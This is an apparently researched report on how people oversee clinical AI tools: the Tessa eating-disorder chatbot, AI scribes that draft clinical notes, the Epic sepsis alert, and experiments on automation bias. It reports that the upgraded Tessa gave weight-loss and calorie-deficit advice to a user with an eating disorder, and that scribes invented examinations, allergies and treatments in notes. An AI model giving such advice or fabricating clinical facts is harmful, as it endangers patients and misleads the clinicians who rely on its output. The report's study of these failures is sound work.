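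Maxwell asked Tessa for tips on healthy eating and whether she could lose weight safely without engaging her eating disorder, according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* Tessa answered that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell told Michigan Public that this might sound harmless to most people, but that focusing on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. Her question had mentioned the disorder, which should have ruled out this advice.

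Maxwell described the conversation on social media. NEDA officials first posted that her claims were a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar replies when she tried Tessa herself. On 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

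### What NEDA, Cass and the researchers said

NEDA's explanation changed within days. VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* reports that Thompson first called Tessa a "closed product" and blamed "bad actors" for trying to trick it. Traffic had risen by 600% the week before. NEDA also told the news channel Cheddar that someone had hacked the chatbot, but later said that Cass had added generative AI without NEDA's knowledge. The upgrade explains the advice better than an attack does, because Maxwell had asked questions that any visitor might ask, and a chatbot limited to Body Positive's scripts would have had no calorie plan to give her.

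The three parties' accounts compare as follows.

| | NEDA | Cass | The researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who knew of the change** | Thompson said nobody had told NEDA, which thought the original system was still running | Rauws said NEDA had reported a faulty answer from the new feature earlier in 2023 | Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said the version they built "couldn't go off the rails" |
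| **What the contract allowed** | Body Positive only, with "zero opportunity for generative programming" | The upgrade, which Rauws said was part of the contract | They had written in 2022 that such partners need clear expectations of each other |
| **Who watched the conversations** | Thompson had called Tessa "moderated"; NEDA passed complaints to Cass | Rauws said Cass fixed faults within an hour once users pointed them out | They read transcripts monthly during development and advised continuing after the program was final |

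The press reports don't quote the contract, so outsiders can't tell whose reading of it is right. Rauws gave no details of the earlier fault, citing the user's privacy, and Thompson said she didn't know which event he meant. Both could be telling the truth. NEDA's staff might have seen a generated answer and mistaken it for a badly scripted one, since the two look the same on the screen.

It is also disputed who wrote some of the fixed text. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorder organisation in Massachusetts, complained that Tessa had told her to choose fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws said this advice came from the prewritten scripts, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, someone else added text to Tessa after the researchers had finished, and no generative model was involved. Ostroff told Michigan Public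 that the effect on a person with an eating disorder is the same either way.

None of these accounts mentions anyone who routinely read the conversations after Tessa went public. Thompson told VentureBeat that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off-message, or about 25. That early figure came from NEDA itself, but it is close to the rate at which staff stepped in during the Therabot trial. Tessa, however, relied on users rather than staff to recognise and report bad advice, and someone in the middle of an eating disorder may well welcome advice to diet.

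NEDA and Cass both apologised, but it is unclear from the public accounts who was responsible. Cass changed the chatbot, and NEDA offered it to vulnerable people. NEDA wasn't paying for the service, so it may have had less say over upgrades, but it was still free to test the chatbot.

### A trial result belongs to one version

The trial tested eight scripted conversations on women at risk of an eating disorder. Maxwell, who had already had an eating disorder, asked open questions and got generated answers. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the generated answers were safe, even though the chatbot had the same name. Sharp and colleagues warned after the incident that nobody can assume an AI chatbot's results will hold after a software upgrade.

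Small changes can also cause trouble. In January 2020 the design team added a reminder for users who hadn't entered their study number. Afterwards the opt-out function stopped working, so people who typed "STOP" kept getting messages. The reviewers caught this because they were still reading transcripts.

A developer can't run a new randomised trial after every correction. For a reworded script, it is probably enough for a clinician to read the new text and someone to check the conversations around it. A change that lets a model write the replies is much bigger, because it removes the main safeguard of the tested version. A deployer's contract could require notice of any such change and new evidence before the new version reaches the public, and could give the deployer the right to refuse the change. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers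 had revalidated all its content.

Tessa appears never to have returned to public use. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) knew of no public use since 2023.

### What scripts offer and what they cost

After the team replaced a line of praise in the script, every later user who reached that point got the new wording. Correcting one generated answer is less reliable, because the next user will phrase the question differently and the model may give a different answer.

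The health professionals and people recovered from eating disorders who helped design the chatbot ED ESSI were similarly cautious, and judged prewritten replies the safest approach. ED ESSI gives people on waiting lists for eating disorder treatment a single 30-minute session. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 people to the chatbot or to web pages on the same topics. Average symptom scores, on a scale from 0 to 6, started at 4.0 in both groups. After one month they had fallen to 3.5 in the chatbot group and 3.9 in the control group, and after three months to 3.1 and 3.7.

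The one-month result is more informative than the three-month result, because treatment with a psychologist may explain part of the later gap. About half of each group had started treatment by one month, but by three months 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started, compared with 21 of the 30 controls. The chatbot may have encouraged people to start treatment, which would itself be a benefit. The trial was small, and participants rated their own symptoms knowing which group they were in. The test that compared the two groups over time showed no significant difference in depression, although the paper's summary claims a greater reduction among chatbot users.

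The evidence for JEM, which teaches short exercises and gives information about eating disorders, is weaker. Over six months in Australia and six in Canada, people opened it more than 8,000 times. Of the 230 who chose to fill in a survey, 92% said they had found the information they wanted. There was no control group, and people who gave up in frustration were probably less likely to answer. Users reported no harm, but they were anonymous and nobody monitored their conversations, so harm could have gone unnoticed. Gemma Sharp helped develop both chatbots and led both evaluations, so independent trials would be valuable.

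JEM also shows how loosely people use the term "rule-based". Users can press buttons or type, and language-processing software matches typed messages to prewritten replies. By the standard Sharp and her co-authors applied to Tessa in 2023, JEM is a hybrid too. It differs from the upgraded Tessa in that it does not use a model to generate its replies.

The drawback is that users often have to adapt to the script. If JEM can't match a message, it describes itself as "just a simple bot", asks the user to try the buttons and lists crisis services. Tessa had similar trouble before its upgrade. When one user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, it sent a chart for rating hunger, which didn't answer the question. The writer who tried Wysa and Woebot for Scientific American found that both chatbots responded similarly whatever the problem, and thought this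 would have been woefully inadequate in a real crisis.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that future versions of JEM could combine scripted safety rules with limited text generation. This might make conversations less rigid, but JEM's developers would have to check the generated replies, as the Therabot team did.

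## AI scribes that draft the clinician's notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. A professional therefore sees the text first, whereas Tessa's generated answers went straight to the person who had asked. On most scales this would count as assistive, the lowest level, because the clinician still treats the patient and decides what enters the record. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels it sits nearer the middle, at level 5, because a human must approve the draft. The safety of the arrangement depends on how well the clinician checks the draft before approving it.

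### From conversation to signature

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how doctors at Stanford Health Care in California use an AI scribe. A doctor records the conversation with a phone app. Software turns the speech into text, and an LLM turns the text into a note. Within minutes after the recording ends, draft text appears in four sections of the patient's record: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The doctor edits the draft, and another section contains an attestation that she told the patient about the scribe and reviewed what it wrote.

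The software's transcription and drafting steps can fail in different ways. A transcript is correct if it matches the words people spoke. *For the record*, a review of this technology for dentists, points out that a clinical note also requires judgement about what is relevant and what the writer can safely omit. A scribe could therefore transcribe every word correctly and still leave an important symptom out of the note.

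Transcription software can also add words. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained hallucinations, meaning whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these were harmful, for instance because they made up associations or implied a false authority. Hallucinations were more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

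Researchers have since concentrated on recordings without any speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version, Whisper large-v3, which wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers produced text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files, while the paper's own system did so for 4.5%. These rates don't carry over to clinics because a consultation is mostly speech, but consultations do include silences while the doctor examines the patient or types.

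### How an LLM writes a note

The LLM receives the transcript and instructions about the format of the note. It then builds the text one fragment (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, given the transcript and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A note of a few hundred words takes hundreds of these steps.

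Suppose a patient has said that he has no chest pain, only some tightness on the stairs, and the draft has reached the word "Patient". The model might give "denies" a probability of 0.90, "reports" 0.08, and all other fragments together 0.02. If the software draws at random in these proportions, about 90 drafts in 100 will continue with "denies chest pain" and about 8 with "reports chest pain". The model chooses later fragments to fit the earlier ones, so after "reports chest pain" it may well add "on exertion". One unlucky draw has then produced a plausible history of heart disease. The doctor sees only the finished sentence, which reads as smoothly as the correct one would have.

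A developer can remove the randomness by having the software always choose the most likely fragment. In this example, every draft would then say "denies". But if the patient had mumbled, the model might have given "denies" 0.55 and "reports" 0.45. The software would still write "denies" every time, and the note would not show that the two words were almost equally likely. Always choosing the most likely fragment makes a note repeatable, including its errors, but doesn't explain why the model gave that fragment the highest probability.

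As with any large neural network, an engineer who had the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could recompute the 0.90 without learning why it was so high. Studying a model's internals can still be useful. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found patterns in Whisper's intermediate values that go along with invented text. By adjusting those values, they reduced the share of non-speech recordings for which large-v3 produced text from 86.9% to 27.3%. These patterns are statistical, however, and don't explain why the model invented any particular sentence.

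Buyers of commercial scribes get much less access than this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three products in *One note in three* and could not obtain even a version number for any of them.

### How small errors add up

A note contains many separate facts, such as symptoms, doses, dates and plans. If a note has 50 facts and the scribe gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. About 39% of notes would therefore contain at least one error, which is about eight drafts a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. To reduce that share to 5%, the scribe would need to get each fact right 99.9% of the time.

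A low error rate per sentence can still leave many notes with at least one error. Fox and colleagues report that in a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. If those errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

Real errors are not independent. Background noise can spoil several facts in one visit, and a misheard name may recur throughout the note. When errors cluster, more notes have none. Fox and colleagues estimated that they had found about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 37% of the notes would have had at least one, but the actual share was 31%. The simple calculation somewhat overstates the share of notes with errors, but it is a reasonable guide.

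### Counting the errors

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercially available AI scribes. Most of the consultations were recordings, either of British clinicians with actors playing patients or of American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. AI models searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each candidate that looked important, and a third settled disagreements. Of 5,898 findings, 618 remained. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one failure.

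Some of the failures were inventions. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", the name of a chemotherapy drug. Other failures were omissions, such as leaving out a diagnosis the doctor had told the patient. The scribes also reversed facts. One note said that a patient with inflamed knees denied swelling and redness, though the examination had found both.

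None of the scribes had access to a patient record, though in many hospitals they would. A record might have prevented the invented identities and dates, and the rate falls to 24.8% when those are excluded.

The rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues had a fifth of the notes reviewed again, the strict procedure flagged 28% of them. They also told a model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, and it flagged 97%. Two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 surviving findings, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be errors. This suggests that 31% is too low, unless the clinicians tended to agree with whatever had been flagged.

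Doctors at the University of California, Davis, assessed drafts from real visits to their own clinics. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% of 356 notes omitted something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained a hallucination. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 5.3% of the notes had one that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. In one note, the scribe had added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. Fox and colleagues found omissions in a similar share of notes (15.4%), although the two teams looked for them in very different ways.

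Officially approved scribes can still make mistakes. Ontario auditors tested 20 systems that the province had already approved for its clinicians. In simulated consultations, nine of them invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*.

### Clinicians' notes also contain errors

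Defenders of scribes can fairly reply that tired doctors write bad notes too. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so we can't tell from their 31% figure whether scribes make records worse. A few other studies have compared scribes' notes with clinicians' own.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated notes with doctors' notes for the same visits. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. Given the rate for doctors, the reviewers must have counted some fairly ordinary discrepancies as hallucinations. Most of the team worked for Suki, the company that sells the scribe, but this result does not favor its product.

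The US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians' notes scored higher in every case. For a patient with back pain, the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' 20.3, according to HealthDay's *ACP* (2026), which also reports that the scribes' notes scored worst on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. However, EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* notes that the difference was not statistically significant in two of the five cases.

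*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on real appointments at an outpatient clinic and found nearly the opposite. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, and the scribe did best on thoroughness and organisation. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy, 4.83 to 4.67 out of 5. The results may conflict because the veterans' clinicians were writing for a study, with no patients waiting, while the outpatient clinicians were writing their usual notes.

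These scores are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Both studies used versions of the same rating form. Fox and colleagues report that when Walker and colleagues (2017) had two people rate each of 220 emergency notes with this form, the two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. All three comparisons favour clinicians on accuracy, sometimes by very little, but the question of overall quality is still open.

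AI scribes also make mistakes that people would not. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe how the stomach drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol became "patient reports no fun". Such absurd errors are probably the safest kind, because any reader will notice them.

### Time and burnout

If scribes don't clearly write better notes, the case for using them depends on whether they help clinicians. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of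 their visits, which may have reduced the measured effect.

Scores for burnout and workload improved somewhat with both scribes. Lukac and colleagues treat these results as provisional. The doctors also knew whether they had been given a scribe, which may have influenced their answers. Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Nobody checked the notes against the conversations, so the trial provides useful evidence about doctors' time but little about the notes' accuracy.

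In a Wisconsin trial, 66 practitioners started using the scribe Abridge at staggered times over 24 weeks. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports that documentation took about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day and that exhaustion fell significantly. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that Abridge's maker did not fund the trial.

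Studies without a control group have produced more striking results. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. But clinicians' impressions of time saved can be unreliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic, while computer logs showed that the heaviest users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes.

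Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout. Part of the explanation may be that doctors value being able to pay more attention to patients, even if the scribe saves no time. The Dutch-speaking cardiologists noticed at once that they made more eye contact and listened better without a keyboard in the way.

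### What a signature can catch

A doctor who doubts a draft note often has only her memory of the conversation to check it against, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suspicious mark can look at the X-ray again. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that some scribes may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks. Where a recording exists, listening to all of it takes as long as the visit and uses up the time the scribe saved.

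Doctors' memories of a visit fade quickly on a busy day. In the Davis pilot, doctors started their quality assessment a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments began more than 21 hours after it. These were special reviews for the study, and doctors may sign ordinary notes sooner. But even a prompt review is difficult, because the doctor has to remember what is missing from the note and be sure that nobody said the plausible things wrongly added to it. A sentence such as "denies chest pain" appears in so many notes that she may not distinctly remember whether the patient said it. Automation bias can also make her less likely to check the note.

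Edit records can't show how carefully doctors read the drafts. Doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had edit data. Those drafts could all have been fine, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problem, or the doctors could have signed them unread. The average share of words edited ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, which is hard to explain by draft quality alone. Fox and colleagues also did not measure how many errors clinicians catch before signing, and they call such a study the obvious next step.

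A second LLM can compare the note with the transcript, if there is one, but it is also poor at detecting missing facts. In related tests by the same team, LLM checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered statements from clean ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. For missing facts, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63.

An error that the clinician misses when signing the note becomes part of the evidence for later decisions. In one of the test consultations, about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. Another doctor who relied on that note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Copying text between notes spreads such errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital records in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated. A false allergy copied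 into five notes looks well established, even though all five entries come from one inaudible answer.

Patients sometimes notice a scribe's errors themselves. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case collected by Healthwatch England, which represents patients. A scan had found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the scribe recorded demyelination. A patient can correct this only if she reads her record and understands the word.

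According to the cardiologists, the clinician remains fully responsible for what she signs, although she did not write the text and cannot find out why the model wrote it. The organisation that deploys the scribe has duties too. NHS England tells adopters to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing their own notes. A hospital should also ask how the supplier calculated its rate, because the same notes can yield 28% or 97% depending on how errors are counted.

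## A sepsis alert that leaves the decision to the clinician

A doctor who uses an AI scribe sees every draft before she signs it, but a sepsis alert notifies her only about patients whose scores are high enough to set it off. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Antibiotics and fluids can stop it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. No single test detects sepsis, according to Popular Science, so clinicians diagnose it from the patient's history, an examination and test results.

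The Epic Sepsis Model is supposed to help clinicians notice patients with sepsis sooner. It is part of the electronic health record made by Epic Systems, an American company whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. About every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, gathering and analysing the information are almost fully automated, while a clinician decides what to do and does it.

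### What hospitals could learn about the model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input from the patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The penalty keeps the weights small during training so the model doesn't fit its examples too closely. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. The inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order because they already suspect an infection.

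Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped evaluate Epic's sepsis model, told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified sepsis in the training examples from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when they would recognise them.

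Singh's own health system had licensed the model. Epic told customers that it was highly accurate, but nobody had independently validated it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic denies being secretive about the model. It told Fierce Healthcare, in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs, and that customers could read its accuracy figures on a company website. So a hospital could find out how the model calculated a score, but patients and outside researchers could not. Even the hospital could not learn from the formula or Epic's figures how often the alerts would be right for its own patients.

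### One alert in eight

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using data from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes across 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

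Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33%. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who did not set one off, was 83%. In 1,000 admissions with 70 cases of sepsis, about 23 of the 70 would set off an alert (0.33 × 70) and 47 would not. About 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis would also set one off (0.17 × 930). Of the 181 alerts, 23, or roughly one in eight, would be correct. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it was 12% in the study.

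Of the patients who received no alert, 95% did not have sepsis. This figure, the negative predictive value, would have been only slightly lower, at 93%, for software that never raised an alert.

False alarms take up staff time and can lead to alert fatigue, where staff stop paying attention to alerts because most of them are wrong. If each patient triggered only one alert and took ten minutes to evaluate, the 158 false alerts would take 26 hours. If staff re-evaluated patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

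The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic cited them as patients staff might otherwise have missed, while Wong and colleagues cited them as evidence that the model added little, since they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Both readings are fair. About one in 38 alerted patients belonged to this group, and a hospital could reasonably accept that ratio if the evaluations were quick and staff kept doing them.

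### Moving the threshold

Epic also objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold without the tuning that a real deployment requires. It said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one suits attending physicians and nurses. The table shows why the choice of threshold matters. The middle row uses Michigan's results, and the other two are invented but plausible for a model of this quality.

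| Threshold | Alerts per 1,000 admissions | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (invented) | 380 | 38 | 342 | 32 | 10% |
| 6, as at Michigan | 181 | 23 | 158 | 47 | 13% |
| Higher (invented) | 60 | 12 | 48 | 58 | 20% |

Raising the threshold makes each alert more likely to be correct, but the model then misses more patients with sepsis. In Epic's own tests, the positive predictive value rose from 16% at a threshold of 4 to 50% at a threshold of 40, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019).

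Epic is right that different users need different thresholds, but this only partly answers the criticism. A higher threshold could not have found any of the 67% of cases that the model missed at a threshold of 6. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hospital committee at Michigan had chosen 6 and that Epic recommended 5 to 8.

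Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to judge a model separately from its threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

### Alerts about patients whom doctors already suspected

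Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. The order enters the record, which raises the model's sepsis score and triggers an alert for a condition she already suspects. A study that counts this alert as a success overstates how useful the model is.

Kamran and colleagues looked for this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected it, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In this last test, 5% of alerts were correct, about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis (4.9%). University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares this accuracy to a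 coin toss. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had started tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the model had little chance to detect sepsis before they suspected it.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about their data, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their results. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' data. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used this version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

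The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had retrained the model. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the test the old model had failed.

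To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Between 13% and 26% of patients flagged by the model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model.

The 60% figure leaves out some patients. The new model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Epic recommends ignoring them. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and the analysis excluded them. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

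The results also depend on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. One standard definition identified 5,832 cases and another 2,366, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across definitions. Under the broadest definition, the model caught 82% of cases at a threshold of 9, and about 11% of its alerts were correct. They also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, although a clinician could easily read it that way.

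A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, shows how much measured accuracy depends on the method of counting. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, using the version without local retraining and Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. When they counted each hospitalisation once, 14.5% of alerts were right and the AUROC was 0.86. But staff receive alerts throughout a stay. When the team checked hourly scores against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell to 0.62.

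Hospitals often respond to this burden by muting a patient's alerts for several hours. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues recommend this but note that it can't make alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because a false alarm early in a stay silenced a later alert that mattered. The result comes from one hospital network and an untuned model, but it is a good reason to test a muting rule before using it.

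### Secrecy and complexity

The first version was simple, and it was opaque only because Epic kept the formula from the public. If Epic had published it, any statistician could have seen how much weight it gave to antibiotics and asked whether the score merely reflected what doctors had already ordered.

The second version is harder to follow even with full access. Tuttle and colleagues report that it uses 66 features, which Epic selected from 900 candidates. A hospital can still measure the model's accuracy, because that requires only the scores and the patients' outcomes, which the hospital has. An editorial published with the 2021 study was therefore too pessimistic, at least about this model, in suggesting that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to local validation.

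### How an alert steers care without deciding it

The clinician formally keeps full control, because she can dismiss any alert and the software can't order a drug, but the model affects whom she sees first. Staff who spend ten minutes on a false alert can't spend them on another patient. By setting the alert threshold, the hospital has already decided how often this will happen.

The human check also covers only one kind of output, the alerts. In the Michigan example, clinicians would review the 181 patients with alerts. The other 819 patients also have a score, which in effect predicts low risk, but nobody has to approve it. This group includes 47 of the 70 sepsis cases. Doctors and nurses still see these patients on their rounds and recognise many cases themselves, so a missing alert does the most harm where staff have come to rely on alerts. Researchers have also studied this reliance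 in experiments with faulty AI advice. Time pressure also makes alerts hard to check, and time-critical software is a particular concern in US law.

### An alert with evidence of benefit

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, may help patients. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes studies of its use in five hospitals. Among more than 6,800 patients with sepsis, mortality was 19% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when none did. When clinicians evaluated the alert within three hours, patients also got antibiotics an average of 1.85 hours sooner.

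How staff used the system probably matters as much as the model. Clinicians could confirm or dismiss each alert, which let the hospitals see whether anyone had responded. They evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38%. In the hospitals' past data, the model caught about 80% of cases. Staff have more reason to keep answering alerts when they find them credible.

This evidence is prospective but not from a randomised trial. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and these patients might have done better anyway. Popular Science also points out that Suchi Saria, the lead researcher, runs the company developing TREWS. Even so, the TREWS studies measured treatment and survival, while the 2026 evaluation of Epic's new model at four health systems was not designed to measure whether patients lived longer.

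### What each party had to check

Epic chose the training data and was in the best position to find out whether the first model was predicting sepsis or doctors' suspicions. It also had to tell customers how it had defined a case and when the scores were unreliable. Its accuracy sheet couldn't resolve these questions because, as Singh told ContagionLive in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, developers choose what to include in such sheets.

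Each hospital had to test the model on its own patients, preferably by running it silently before sending any alerts. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the old model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several conditions. Good results elsewhere were therefore weak evidence that the model would work locally. The hospital also had to choose an alert threshold that its staff could keep up with and track the cases the model missed, since these don't appear in the alert log.

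The clinician has to examine the patient whatever the score. She is responsible for the decision to treat or wait, but she usually has no say in the alert threshold and no time to study the model. She can still learn from her hospital how many alerts are correct and how many sepsis cases trigger no alert.

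## Experiments on clinicians who review faulty AI advice

A doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft and a nurse who answers a sepsis alert are both supposed to notice when the software is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Researchers can't easily measure how well clinicians catch errors in ordinary practice, because nobody has a list of the wrong outputs. They therefore plant errors in the advice and count how often clinicians follow the faulty advice.

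Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a wrong suggestion (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an omission error).

### Planted errors in medical images

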